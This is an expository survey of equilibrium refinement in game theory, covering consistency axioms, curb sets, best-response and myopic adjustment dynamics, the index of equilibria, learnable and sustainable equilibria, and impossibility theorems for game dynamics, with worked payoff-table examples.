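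The violation arises because a point-valued rule specifies only the profile, not the mistakes that justify it. Suppose instead that a solution consists of a profile s together with a sequence of completely mixed profiles to which s is a best response. If the same pair is a solution of two games, it is a solution of every weighted average of them, because expected payoffs in the averaged game are the same weighted average of expected payoffs in the two games. Perfect equilibrium defined this way is consistent, but its defender gives up the idea that we can transfer a strategy profile from one game to another without transferring the beliefs behind it.

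Assuming the same mistakes in every game doesn't reconcile the axioms. If all mistakes are equally likely, Top is better than Bottom in both Game A and Game B, so the conflict disappears. But if Game A contains three copies of Column 1, the column player is three times as likely to slip to one of them as to Column 2. The row player then does better with Bottom, which violates consequentialism.

Another option is to give up non-emptiness. In response to Norde and colleagues, *On the inconsistency of equilibrium refinement* (2003) proposes a refinement of strict equilibrium that may have no solution, and identifies a class of games on which the refinement is still consistent. It also proposes a selection procedure that satisfies a weaker consistency requirement.

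A weaker axiom, narrow bracketing, might also replace averaging consistency. It requires that players who would choose certain profiles in two unrelated games choose the same profiles when they play both at once. Brandl summarizes a 2025 result by Fedor Sandomirskiy and colleagues, which shows that a non-empty rule satisfying narrow bracketing, anonymity, rationality and monotonicity in expected payoffs selects only Nash equilibria. The result doesn't show that the rule must select all of them. Perfect equilibrium satisfies narrow bracketing, because we can combine the mistakes from the two games.

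Refinement is no easier when players can coordinate through a mediator. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends a strategy to each player, and each does best to follow the recommendation if the others do. Brandl proves that only one non-empty rule satisfies a similar set of axioms, and that rule selects exactly the correlated equilibria. The axioms include averaging consistency and a requirement that the set of solutions be convex. A non-empty rule that removes even one correlated equilibrium must therefore violate at least one of these axioms.

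### Restricting the class of games

The proofs use games with a single equilibrium, and a narrower class of games may not contain the ones they need. Brandl and Brandt note that the first half of their proof also works for potential games, but they haven't examined which narrower classes the second half works for.

For potential games the second half fails. The rule that keeps the maximizers of the potential satisfies all the axioms of both theorems:

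- **Non-emptiness.** The potential of a finite game has a maximum.
- **Rationality.** Every maximizer is a Nash equilibrium, and in a one-player game the potential is the player's payoff, up to a constant.
- **Consequentialism.** Duplicate strategies have the same potential.
- **Averaging consistency.** The average of two games has the average of their potentials, so a profile that maximizes both potentials also maximizes the average.
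- **Reduced-game consistency.** If the remaining players could raise the potential after the others commit, the original profile would not have maximized it.

Yet in the coordination game with payoffs of 10 and 1, the rule keeps only the equilibrium with a payoff of 10. A refinement can therefore treat related games consistently and still remove equilibria, if the class of games is narrow enough. The rule does not apply to the entry game, which has only an ordinal potential.

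### Selecting sets of strategies

In *The consistency principle for set-valued solutions*, Dufwenberg, Norde and colleagues (2001) extend reduced-game consistency to rules whose solutions are sets of strategies for each player. They find that these rules can have desirable properties that rules selecting strategy profiles lack, and they propose that normative game theory should move toward such rules.

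One example is the minimal curb set, which Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull introduced in 1991. *An axiomatization of minimal curb sets* (Voorneveld, Kets and Norde, 2005) characterizes it with axioms. A curb set ("closed under rational behaviour") contains some strategies for each player, including every best response to any belief that opponents stay within the set. It is minimal if it contains no smaller curb set. Every finite game has a minimal curb set, and every curb set contains a Nash equilibrium. In a one-player game, the minimal curb set consists of all the optimal strategies.

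In the entry game, entering and acquiescing form a minimal curb set because each is the only best response to the other. A curb set that includes staying out must include both of the incumbent's plans, since both are best responses to staying out. It must then also include entering, the best response to acquiescing. That makes it the whole game, which isn't minimal, so the rule excludes the equilibria in which the entrant stays out. In the coordination game, each pure equilibrium is a minimal curb set. The mixed equilibrium is in neither set, so the rule excludes it, whereas perfect equilibrium, proper equilibrium and strategic stability all keep it.

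Consistency is easier to satisfy when solutions are sets of strategy profiles. If some players commit to strategies in a curb set, the other players' best responses still lie in their part of it, so that part is a curb set of the reduced game and contains a minimal one. In the game with the outsider, the only curb set is the whole game. When the outsider commits, the solution can shrink to entering and acquiescing without contradicting the solution of the larger game. A rule that selects individual profiles can't narrow its solution this way, because the solution is already a single profile.

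The drawback is that curb sets can be too large. Van Damme objects that they allow players to use any best response, even one that is worse than another, for example because it is weakly dominated. Suppose that staying out earns the entrant 2, while entering earns it 1 if the incumbent acquiesces and 3 if the incumbent blunders, which would also lower the incumbent's own payoff. The entrant should stay out, because the incumbent would acquiesce to entry. But blundering is a best response for an incumbent that is certain of no entry, so a curb set that contains staying out must also contain blundering, and therefore entering. The only curb set is the whole game, so requiring a curb set rules nothing out.

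## Which equilibria are stable under best-response dynamics?

A curb set contains every best response to play inside it, so players who start there and switch only to best responses never leave. To predict where in the set they end up, we need a rule for how play changes over time. We can then keep the equilibria that are asymptotically stable, meaning that play that starts near one stays near it and converges to it.

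### Best-response dynamics

Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui proposed such a rule in 1991. A large population plays the game, and the vector x lists the share of people using each pure strategy. In every short interval a few people reconsider, and they switch to a best response to current play. Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, describes these people as rational but myopic, because they ignore how play will change later. In symbols, the rate of change of x satisfies

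ẋ ∈ B(x) − x,

where B is the best-response correspondence. This is a differential inclusion and not an equation, because B(x) contains many points when strategies tie, and several paths can then start from the same place. While a single strategy is the best response, the path heads straight towards it and the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). George Brown had studied a mathematically equivalent process, fictitious play, around 1950.

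Du uses this coordination game as an example:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| b | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let x be the share of the population that plays a. Then a earns 1 + x and b earns 2 − x, so a is the best response when x is above 1/2. If x starts at 0.51, everyone who reconsiders switches to a, and the share playing b falls from 0.49 to below 0.01 by time 3.9. If x starts at 0.49, the population moves to b in the same way. Both pure equilibria are therefore asymptotically stable, but the mixed equilibrium is unstable because any small departure from it grows.

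The entry game needs two populations, one of entrants and one of incumbents. Let p be the share of entrants who enter and q the share of incumbents who plan to fight. While p is positive, incumbents who reconsider switch to acquiescing, so q falls in proportion to e^(−t). Entrants prefer to stay out while q is above 2/3, so p falls too. But even if every incumbent plans to fight at the start, q drops to 2/3 at time 0.41, when p is still two-thirds of its initial value. From then on entering is the better choice, and play converges to (enter, acquiesce). This happens for any positive initial p, however small, so the segment of equilibria in which the entrant stays out is not asymptotically stable.

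When the incumbent gets 3.01 instead of 3 at (stay out, fight), that equilibrium is strict and therefore asymptotically stable. But if every incumbent initially plans to fight, play converges to it only if fewer than about 1.5% of entrants initially come in. With more entry, the share q of incumbents planning to fight falls below 2/3 before entry becomes rare enough for fighting to pay. Perfect equilibrium rules out (stay out, fight) when the payoff is 3 but not when it is 3.01, even though the two games behave almost alike under best-response dynamics.

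### Other ways of adjusting

People may not switch straight to a best response. Swinkels (1993), in *Adjustment Dynamics and Rational Play in Games*, studied a much wider class, the myopic adjustment dynamics, which includes simple models of imitation, experimentation and learning. For one population with payoff matrix A, the defining condition is

ẋ · Ax ≥ 0.

The vector Ax lists what each strategy earns against current play, so the condition means that people move, on balance, towards strategies that earn more. Nash equilibria must also be rest points. Du further requires the speed of adjustment to change without jumps, which excludes best-response dynamics even though they meet the payoff condition.

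The replicator dynamic from biology belongs to this class. The growth rate of each strategy's share equals the strategy's payoff minus the population's average payoff, so ẋ · Ax is the variance of payoffs in the population, which can't be negative.

With only two strategies, only one direction of adjustment improves payoffs, so no myopic adjustment dynamic can lead back to the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game. With three or more strategies, many directions can improve payoffs.

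An early refinement of this kind also came from biology. John Maynard Smith and George Price called a strategy x̂ evolutionarily stable if x̂ · Ax > x · Ax for every other x close to it, which means x̂ does better against a slightly different population than that population does against itself. Suppose two people each choose a or b, and both get 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The equal mixture earns 1/2 against any population. A population in which a share x plays a earns 2x(1 − x) against itself, which is less than 1/2 unless x = 1/2. The equal mixture is therefore evolutionarily stable. Under best-response dynamics, a population that starts at x = 0.9 reaches the equal mixture at time 0.59.

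Hofbauer proves that if a completely mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable, best-response paths from every starting point reach it in finite time. His proof tracks the gap between the best available payoff and the average payoff, which is zero only at an equilibrium and, in these games, shrinks at least in proportion to its size. Sandholm's *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (2010) shows that regular evolutionarily stable strategies are asymptotically stable under best-response dynamics and several other families of dynamics.

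Many games, however, have no evolutionarily stable strategy. The equal mixture is the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. It earns 0 against every population, and every population earns 0 against itself, so the strict inequality fails. A refinement that is non-empty for generic games must impose a weaker condition.

### The index

The index of an equilibrium is an integer that gives information about every myopic adjustment dynamic. *The Index +1 Principle* (McLennan 2016) introduces it with a function from the interval [0, 1] to itself, whose fixed points are where its graph meets the diagonal. A fixed point has index +1 if the graph crosses the diagonal from above to below, and −1 if it crosses from below to above. When every fixed point is a clean crossing, the graph starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so there is one more downward crossing than upward and the indices add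 up to +1.

In the coordination game, let x be the share of people who choose a, and let f(x) be the share who would choose a if people usually, but not always, chose the best response to x. The graph of f is S-shaped and crosses the diagonal near 0, at 1/2 and near 1. If x moves towards f(x), x rises where the graph is above the diagonal and falls where it is below. So x converges to one of the outer crossings, which have index +1, and moves away from the crossing at 1/2, which has index −1.

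For a generic symmetric two-player game, there is an explicit formula. Add a constant to all payoffs to make them positive, and let A_x̂ be the part of the payoff matrix that contains only the k strategies that x̂ uses. Then

index(x̂) = (−1)^(k−1) × the sign of det A_x̂.

A pure equilibrium has k = 1 and a positive determinant, so its index is +1. In the coordination game, the determinant for the mixed equilibrium is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, and k = 2, so the index is −1. The indices of the three equilibria sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = +1.

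Now add a third strategy c, so that players get 2 if they match and 1 if they don't.

| Equilibria of the 3-by-3 game | Number | Determinant | Index of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Equal mixture of two strategies | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Equal mixture of all three | 1 | 4 | +1 |

The indices again add up to 3 − 3 + 1 = +1.

The formula covers symmetric equilibria in a single population. In the game where people want to choose differently, the equal mixture is the only symmetric equilibrium, so its index is +1. If the two roles have separate populations, the game also has two strict equilibria, in which one role plays a and the other plays b. Each of these has index +1, and the mixture has index −1. The mixture then repels play, although it attracts play in a single population.

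A component of equilibria also has an index, which is the sum of the indices of the equilibria that appear near it after a small generic change in the payoffs. In the entry game, (enter, acquiesce) is strict, so it has index +1, which leaves 0 for the stay-out segment. Accordingly, a small generic payoff change either eliminates the segment or leaves a strict equilibrium with index +1 and a mixed one with index −1 near it. If a component's index isn't zero, every game with nearly the same payoffs has an equilibrium close to the component, and the component contains a Kohlberg-Mertens stable set.

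McLennan proves that deleting strategies that are not best responses to any equilibrium in a component leaves the component's index unchanged. Adding the blunder to the entry game made the threat to fight part of a perfect equilibrium but left the index of the stay-out segment at 0.

### What the index of an attracting component must be

Demichelis and Ritzberger (2000; journal version 2003) found the general link between the index and dynamics in *From evolutionary to strategic stability*. If a component is asymptotically stable under at least one of a broad class of dynamics that never move a player against her own payoff, then its index equals its Euler characteristic. The Euler characteristic is a number that describes a set's shape: 1 for any convex set, including a single point, 0 for a closed loop and 2 for the surface of a ball. An isolated equilibrium can therefore be asymptotically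 stable under such a dynamic only if its index is +1.

McLennan's proof sketch has two steps. First, we can gradually change any dynamic in the class into any other without creating a rest point on the border of a small region around the component, so the index depends only on the game. Second, if the component attracts play, the dynamic eventually carries the whole region close to the component. We can then deform this motion into a map that sends the region onto the component and leaves each point of the component fixed. The index of such a map is the component's Euler characteristic.

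The stay-out segment in the entry game has index 0 and Euler characteristic 1, so no dynamic in the class makes it asymptotically stable. The result for best-response dynamics is therefore not specific to that rule.

Demichelis and Ritzberger also prove that an attracting component contains a strategically stable set if its Euler characteristic isn't zero. So players who only adjust towards higher payoffs can end up at equilibria that meet the most demanding standards of rational play. Dieter Balkenborg and Dries Vermeulen studied a game that shows that the condition on the Euler characteristic matters. In this game, three players each choose heads or tails, and all get 0 if all three choices match and 1 otherwise.

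- In one equilibrium everyone mixes equally, and the players expect 3/4.
- In all the others, one player chooses heads for certain, another chooses tails for certain, and the third does anything. These equilibria give the players 1 and form a closed loop.

Because the players share the same payoff, adjustment can only raise it, and under suitable dynamics the loop attracts all play nearby. The loop's index therefore equals its Euler characteristic, 0, which leaves an index of +1 for the equal mixture. But if one player moves slightly towards heads and another moves equally far towards tails, the common payoff rises above 3/4, and play can't return to the mixture. The mixture is strategically stable even though play moves away from it, while Balkenborg and Vermeulen proved that the loop, which attracts play, is not stable in Mertens's sense.

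For some payoffs, no component passes the test at all. McLennan takes an example from Kohlberg and Mertens, which looks like this with the strategies renamed and reordered:

| | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| V | 0, −1 | −2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| W | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The game has six pure equilibria: (U, U), (U, V), (W, V), (W, W), (V, W) and (V, U). Each shares a strategy with the next, and the last shares one with the first. The mixtures between neighbours are also equilibria, and together they all form a single loop. This loop is the only component, so its index is +1. Its Euler characteristic is 0, and because this differs from the index, no dynamic in the class makes the loop asymptotically stable. A small change in the payoffs can create strict equilibria, which are asymptotically stable.

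### Learnable equilibria

In 2003 Hofbauer proposed keeping every equilibrium that is asymptotically stable under at least one myopic adjustment dynamic, and called such equilibria learnable. He stated that in a generic two-player game an equilibrium is learnable if and only if its index is +1, but never published a proof. Demichelis and Ritzberger's theorem implies that learnable equilibria have index +1. Du proved the converse for generic symmetric games in June 2026.

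Du's argument starts from an equilibrium x̂ that uses all n strategies. Let y be the displacement of the population from x̂ in the first n − 1 strategies. The payoff advantages of these strategies over the last one are then the entries of Cy, where C is a matrix of payoff differences. An index of +1 means that det C has the sign of (−1)^(n−1).

1. Look for a dynamic of the form ẏ = MCy. It satisfies the payoff condition if z · Mz ≥ 0 for every z, which means that M never turns a direction by more than a right angle.
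2. With three strategies, C is a 2-by-2 matrix with entries c₁₁, c₁₂, c₂₁ and c₂₂, and det C is positive. Let M = αI + βJ, where α is positive, I is the identity matrix and J rotates the plane by a right angle.
3. A linear system in the plane converges to zero if its matrix has a positive determinant and a negative trace. The determinant of MC is (α² + β²) det C, which is positive. Its trace is α(c₁₁ + c₂₂) + β(c₁₂ − c₂₁).
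4. Unless c₁₂ and c₂₁ are equal, a large enough β with the right sign makes the trace negative, so x̂ is asymptotically stable.
5. With more strategies, index +1 implies that C has an even number of positive eigenvalues. Du groups them in pairs and applies the same rotation to each pair.

If x̂ leaves some strategies unused, they earn strictly less in a generic game, so the dynamic can drive them out.

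In a generic game, every equilibrium has index +1 or −1 and the indices add up to +1, so there is always one more learnable equilibrium than unlearnable ones. The refinement therefore leaves at least one equilibrium in every generic symmetric game, and it removes k of the 2k + 1 equilibria. Perfect equilibrium, proper equilibrium and strategic stability remove none.

The 3-by-3 coordination game shows why the theorem needs genericity. The equal mixture of all three strategies has index +1, but the trace is never negative. C has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so c₁₂ = c₂₁ and the trace is 4α for every β. A more direct argument is that the payoff matrix is symmetric, so the average payoff in the population, 1 + x_a² + x_b² + x_c², never falls under a myopic adjustment dynamic. The equal mixture minimizes this average, so play that has left it can't come back.

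A small change in the payoffs makes the equal mixture learnable. Suppose a earns 1.01 instead of 1 against b, b earns 1.01 against c, and c earns 1.01 against a. The equal mixture is still an equilibrium, and the trace is now 3.98α + 0.03β. With α = 1, the trace is negative only if β is below about −133. M then turns the direction of movement by more than 89.5 degrees, so the population moves almost sideways, with hardly any gain in payoff.

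Best-response dynamics doesn't move this way. If a is slightly more common than b and c, which are equally common, a is the only best response and everyone ends up playing a. Learnability requires only that some dynamic in the class lead back to the equilibrium, and that dynamic may be implausible as a description of behaviour. Learnability is more useful for ruling equilibria out, because an equilibrium with index −1 fails under every dynamic in the class.

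Experiments give some support to that half of the result. McLennan reviews a 1990 study by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which seven groups of eleven people each played a different coordination game for 22 rounds, with changing partners. Every group converged to a pure equilibrium, sometimes one that was worse for everybody. These experiments don't isolate the role of the index, though, because only pure equilibria are dynamically stable in such games.

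### Sustainable equilibria

Myerson reached the index by a different argument in the 1990s. He argued that when people play a game that is familiar in their society, past play makes some equilibria into norms, and he called the equilibria that could become norms sustainable. Hofbauer gave a definition that doesn't use dynamics, in which an equilibrium is sustainable if we can make it the game's only equilibrium by adding or deleting strategies that are not best responses to it.

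*On Sustainable Equilibria* (Govindan, Laraki and Pahl, 2020) illustrates the definition with a battle of the sexes. In the original game, player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 chooses L or R. The paper then adds the strategies X and Y.

| | L | R | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | −2, 4 |
| X | 1, 0 | 4, −2 | −1, −1 |

X strictly dominates B, and Y strictly dominates R. Once B and R are eliminated, T strictly dominates X and L strictly dominates Y. The strict equilibrium (T, L) is then the only one left, so it is sustainable. A similar pair of added strategies makes (B, R) sustainable, but no added strategies make the mixed equilibrium sustainable.

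Govindan and colleagues prove that a regular equilibrium is sustainable if and only if its index is +1, for any number of players. Arndt von Schemde and Bernhard von Stengel had shown this for two. Adding or deleting strategies that are not best responses to an equilibrium doesn't change its index, and if a game has only one equilibrium, its index is +1. An equilibrium that can be made unique in this way must therefore have index +1. Conversely, if an equilibrium has index +1, the indices of all the others add up to zero. We can then alter the map whose fixed points are the equilibria, away from the one we want to keep, until the other fixed points cancel out. The hard part is to add strategies and payoffs that reproduce the altered map in a game.

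The equal mixture in the 3-by-3 coordination game has index +1, so it is sustainable, although no myopic adjustment dynamic converges to it. It is hard to accept as a possible norm, since a slight tilt towards any one strategy would give everybody a reason to switch to that strategy. Hofbauer also conjectured that every regular game has at least one equilibrium that is asymptotically stable under some natural dynamic. Govindan and colleagues describe this conjecture as open, but Du's theorem now settles it for generic symmetric games.

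### One dynamic or all of them?

Which equilibria attract play depends heavily on whether we require convergence under one suitable dynamic or under every dynamic in a class. In *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004) studied two-player games in which people choose best responses with some noise. They showed that a mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable under every such noisy best-response dynamic only if a linear transformation of the payoffs makes the game zero-sum.

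*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) extends this line of work to any number of players. At a completely mixed equilibrium, a matrix describes how each player's incentives change with the strategies. A player's payoff is linear in her own strategy, so her own mixture doesn't affect her incentives. The diagonal blocks of the matrix are therefore zero, and its eigenvalues add up to zero. This means that if play moves towards the equilibrium in some directions, it moves away in others, unless the eigenvalues are all purely imaginary, in which case play circles the equilibrium. So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues are all purely imaginary however the players weight the different directions in which they could improve.

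Matching pennies passes this test and the coordination game fails it. If an equilibrium lies in a region where every point passes, players who take small enough steps towards noisy best responses converge to a point as close to it as we like, though less noise requires smaller steps. If the equilibrium itself fails the test, some form of noise makes play move away from it, however small the steps are.

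So and Ma connect the condition with efficiency. In such a region, no small joint move would make every player better off, ignoring the parts of each player's payoff that she can't influence. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game fails this test too, since both players would gain by moving together towards a.

The refinement rules out less when more kinds of dynamics are allowed. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) lets players track variables beyond their current strategies, without knowing the others' payoffs. For every regular, completely mixed equilibrium, including those with index −1, some dynamic of this kind converges to it. No single dynamic works for all games, because one that converges in one network of two-player games can fail in another. A refinement that keeps every equilibrium some such dynamic can reach rules out no completely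 mixed equilibrium in generic games.

Each player could instead follow the regularized leader, choosing the strategy with the best record so far after subtracting a penalty (the regularizer) that discourages extreme choices. In *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) recall that in finite games only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under the continuous-time version of this rule. Requiring such stability therefore rules out every equilibrium of the Top/Bottom game. For games with a continuum of actions, Lotidis and colleagues call an equilibrium strategically robust if it remains an equilibrium after every small change in the players' marginal payoffs. They prove that all such equilibria attract play with high probability, whatever the penalty. They also describe a non-robust equilibrium that attracts every path under one penalty and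 none under another.

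## Does best-response dynamics lead to a solution in every game?

In a generic symmetric game, every equilibrium with index +1 attracts play under some myopic adjustment dynamic, but not necessarily under best-response dynamics. Best-response dynamics can move away from a game's only equilibrium, as in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win gives a payoff of 1 and a loss gives −2. The table gives the payoffs to the row strategy.

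| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 |

If r, p and s are the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors, Rock earns s − 2p, Paper earns r − 2s and Scissors earns p − 2r. These payoffs add up to −1, so the highest of them, v, is at least −1/3, and it equals −1/3 only when all three payoffs are equal. This happens only at the equal mixture, which is the game's only equilibrium and has index +1.

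Suppose the population starts away from the equilibrium. While Rock is the best response, the population moves towards all-Rock, where Rock earns 0, so Rock's payoff approaches 0 in proportion to e^(−t). Eventually Paper overtakes Rock, and Paper's payoff then approaches 0 in the same way. The highest payoff, v, therefore approaches 0 whichever strategy is ahead. If v starts at −0.33, barely above its equilibrium value, it reaches −0.01 by time 3.5, and the population can't return to the equilibrium.

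Following a 1995 analysis by Andrea Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, Viossat (2012) describes in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria* how play instead converges to a cycle around the Shapley triangle, on which v = 0. In this game the corners (r, p, s) are (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), (4/7, 1/7, 2/7) and (2/7, 4/7, 1/7). At the first corner Rock replaces Scissors as the best response, and the population moves halfway towards all-Rock, reaching the second corner, where Paper replaces Rock. Each side takes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of time, so a full circuit takes about 2.08. The average payoff on the cycle is always above −1/3, so people are slightly better off than in equilibrium.

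The outcome depends on the sizes of the win and the loss. If both are 1, the lowest possible v is 0, which occurs only at the equal mixture, so play converges to it. If the win is larger than the loss, play spirals inwards and reaches the equilibrium in finite time. The index is +1 in all these cases. Du's construction turns the direction of movement by about 13 degrees, which gives a dynamic that converges even when the loss is 2, but people who switch to best responses don't move in that direction.

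### When the equilibrium strategies die out

In the Shapley triangle, players still use the equilibrium strategies. Viossat combined two games of this kind so that players stop using them.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −4 | −4 | 3 | 0 | −5 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
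| 6 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | 1 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is the equal mixture of strategies 1, 2 and 3. It earns −2/3 against itself, while strategies 4, 5 and 6 each earn −5/3 against it.

1. If play starts near this equilibrium, it cycles outwards through strategies 1, 2 and 3 towards their Shapley triangle.
2. One corner of that triangle has shares 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13. Strategy 4 earns 11/13 there, and strategies 1 to 3 earn at most 0, so people start switching to strategy 4 before play settles into the cycle.
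3. While people are switching to one strategy, another can overtake it only by earning more against it than it earns against itself. Only 5 does so against 4, only 6 against 5, and only 4 against 6.
4. Play therefore cycles among 4, 5 and 6 forever, and the shares of 1, 2 and 3 shrink in proportion to e^(−t).

In this game, almost every path of best-response dynamics ends up using none of the strategies in the game's only equilibrium, yet every non-empty refinement must select that equilibrium. The argument uses only strict inequalities, so it also works for every symmetric game with nearly the same payoffs. Viossat proves a similar result for the replicator dynamic, using a game with seven strategies.

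### An impossibility theorem

Might some other rule of adjustment work in every game? Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, consider all deterministic rules under which play moves continuously and depends only on the current profile. The rule need not respect payoffs at all. Their definition of convergence has three requirements:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
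- Some continuous function V on the strategy profiles strictly decreases along every path, except at equilibria.
- V has the same value at all equilibria in the same component.

They prove that no rule meets these requirements in the game from Kohlberg and Mertens whose equilibria form a single loop. The theorem is purely about shape, and the core of the argument is short:

1. Suppose a rule met the requirements. Since the loop is the only component, V must be lowest there, and every path must approach it.
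2. After a long enough time, the rule has therefore moved every profile into a thin tube around the loop.
3. The set of all profiles is convex, so we can shrink the loop to a point within it. If we apply the rule to each stage of this shrinking, the whole process takes place inside the tube. The loop we started from hasn't moved, because equilibria are rest points.
4. But a loop that runs around a tube can't shrink to a point inside it.

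The third requirement matters a great deal. Suppose the rule is to move straight towards one fixed equilibrium y, slowing to a stop at any other equilibrium. Every path then ends at an equilibrium. In the loop game, however, some paths lead away from another equilibrium z towards y. V would have to fall along such a path but have the same value at both ends, which is impossible.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, rank the possible definitions and point out that the theorem covers only the most demanding one. Moving straight towards a fixed equilibrium qualifies in every game if we require only that every path converge to an equilibrium, or also that some function decrease along the way. In games without ties, it meets all three requirements above. But it is useless as a model of learning, because players would have to know the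 equilibrium to know which way to move. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that even a single step of any rule that always converges is similarly hard to compute. The conjecture is open.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) also gives a version of the theorem for approximate equilibria, in which players may fall slightly short of their best payoffs. This version holds for a set of games with positive measure, so it doesn't depend on exact ties. But it assumes that play stops at, or keeps returning to, every approximate equilibrium, which is a strong assumption when some players there could still gain by moving. The theorem also doesn't cover random rules. Players who keep jumping to random profiles will eventually land close to an equilibrium, though it may take a very long time.

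### Games in which best-response dynamics converges

In two-player zero-sum games, best-response dynamics always converges to the set of equilibria. Let w be player 1's payoff if she best-responded to player 2's current strategy, minus her payoff if player 2 best-responded to her current strategy. This is the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses, so it is zero only in equilibrium. As both players move towards their best responses, each of these two payoffs moves towards what player 1 would get if both played those best responses. The difference w therefore shrinks in proportion to its size, falling as e^(−t). In matching pennies with stakes of 1, if both players start at heads, w starts at 2 and is below 0.01 by time 5.3.

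Biggar and colleagues also list potential games and two-player games in which one player has only two strategies. In a potential game, every move towards a best response raises the potential, so play can't cycle. Faure and Roth (2018), in *Stochastic approximations of set-valued dynamical systems*, prove that a closed, connected set of local maximizers of the potential attracts all nearby play if no other local maximizers are close to it.

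They also show how a component of equilibria can fail this test. In their example, both players receive the same payoff, and the game is a version of the entry game with the strategies renamed.

| | Fight | Acquiesce |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 1 | 1 |
| Enter | 0 | 2 |

In one component of equilibria, the entrant stays out and the incumbent acquiesces with probability at most 1/2. The equilibrium where this probability is exactly 1/2 isn't a local maximizer, because the payoff rises above 1 if a few entrants come in and slightly more than half of incumbents acquiesce. Best-response dynamics leads play away from this component to (enter, acquiesce), as in the original entry game.

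Every potential game has at least one component of equilibria that attracts play under best-response dynamics. The potential is constant on each component of equilibria, and every local maximizer is an equilibrium. A component that contains a global maximizer therefore consists entirely of global maximizers, and no other local maximizers lie near it. So keeping only the attracting components always leaves at least one in a potential game, although it leaves none in the rock-paper-scissors game above.

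### Sets closed under best responses

Every game has an attracting set, though it may not be a single equilibrium. The obvious candidates are curb sets, which contain every best response to play inside them. Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics (2013), in *Refined best reply correspondence and dynamics*, prove that the mixtures of strategies in a curb set form an asymptotically stable set under best-response dynamics. When play is close enough to this set, every best response still lies in it, so the share of play on other strategies shrinks in proportion to e^(−t).

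Curb sets can exclude strategies that survive under other dynamics. Suppose two players play matching pennies, where the winner gets 4 and the loser 0, and each has a third option that earns at most 0.2. An equal mixture of heads and tails strictly dominates this option, so it is never a best response, and the smallest curb set contains only heads and tails. But a losing player gets 0, so if players switch to anything that improves their current payoff, some will pick the third option. The smallest set closed under such switches contains every strategy.

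At other times curb sets exclude nothing. In Viossat's game, the only curb set is the whole game, because strategies 1 to 3 lead to 4, 5 and 6, and the best responses to an equal mixture of 4, 5 and 6 are 1, 2 and 3. Yet almost every path ends up among 4, 5 and 6.

### The refined best-response correspondence

Curb sets can also be too large because they include best responses that are optimal only in an exact tie. That is why the only curb set in van Damme's example is the whole game. Here is the example with numbers for the incumbent's payoffs:

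| | Acquiesce | Blunder |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Enter | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Blundering is a best response for the incumbent only if no one enters.

Balkenborg and colleagues remove such best responses. They call a pure strategy a refined best response to a profile x if there are profiles arbitrarily close to x at which it is the player's only best response and every other player also has a unique best response. The refined best-response correspondence maps x to the set of profiles in which every player mixes only over refined best responses to x.

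In this example, acquiescing is the incumbent's only best response to any positive probability of entry, so blundering is never a refined best response. If the incumbent acquiesces, the entrant's only best response is to stay out. Staying out and acquiescing therefore form a set that is closed under refined best responses, and this is the sensible prediction.

The refined correspondence is the smallest that meets four conditions. Players should choose independently, each player should have at least one best response available at every profile, the values should be closed and convex, and the graph should be closed, so that any strategy available arbitrarily close to a profile is also available at the profile itself. At almost every profile the best response is unique, so any correspondence that meets these conditions must include it. Because its graph is closed, it must also include the limits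 of these unique best responses, and because its values are convex, it must include their mixtures. The refined correspondence contains exactly these strategies, and it meets all four conditions itself.

The argument requires that no player have two strategies that always earn her the same payoff. Otherwise we could drop either one, and there would be no smallest correspondence.

A smaller correspondence allows fewer paths, so a set that is asymptotically stable under any of these correspondences is also asymptotically stable under the refined one. In the example, ordinary best-response dynamics lets incumbents drift towards blundering when nobody enters, until entering is better than staying out. Refined best-response dynamics doesn't allow this drift, so (stay out, acquiesce) is asymptotically stable.

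Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics (2012), in *The refined best-response correspondence in normal form games*, prove that in two-player games the refined best responses are the best responses that are neither weakly dominated nor equivalent to a mixture of other strategies. With more players, the refined correspondence can exclude other best responses too. In the earlier game with Safe and Risky, it excludes Risky when the other two players choose Good. Risky isn't weakly dominated, but Safe is the only best response to all nearby mixed play. In generic normal-form games every best response is a refined one, so the correspondence matters mainly for games with built-in ties, such as those derived from game trees.

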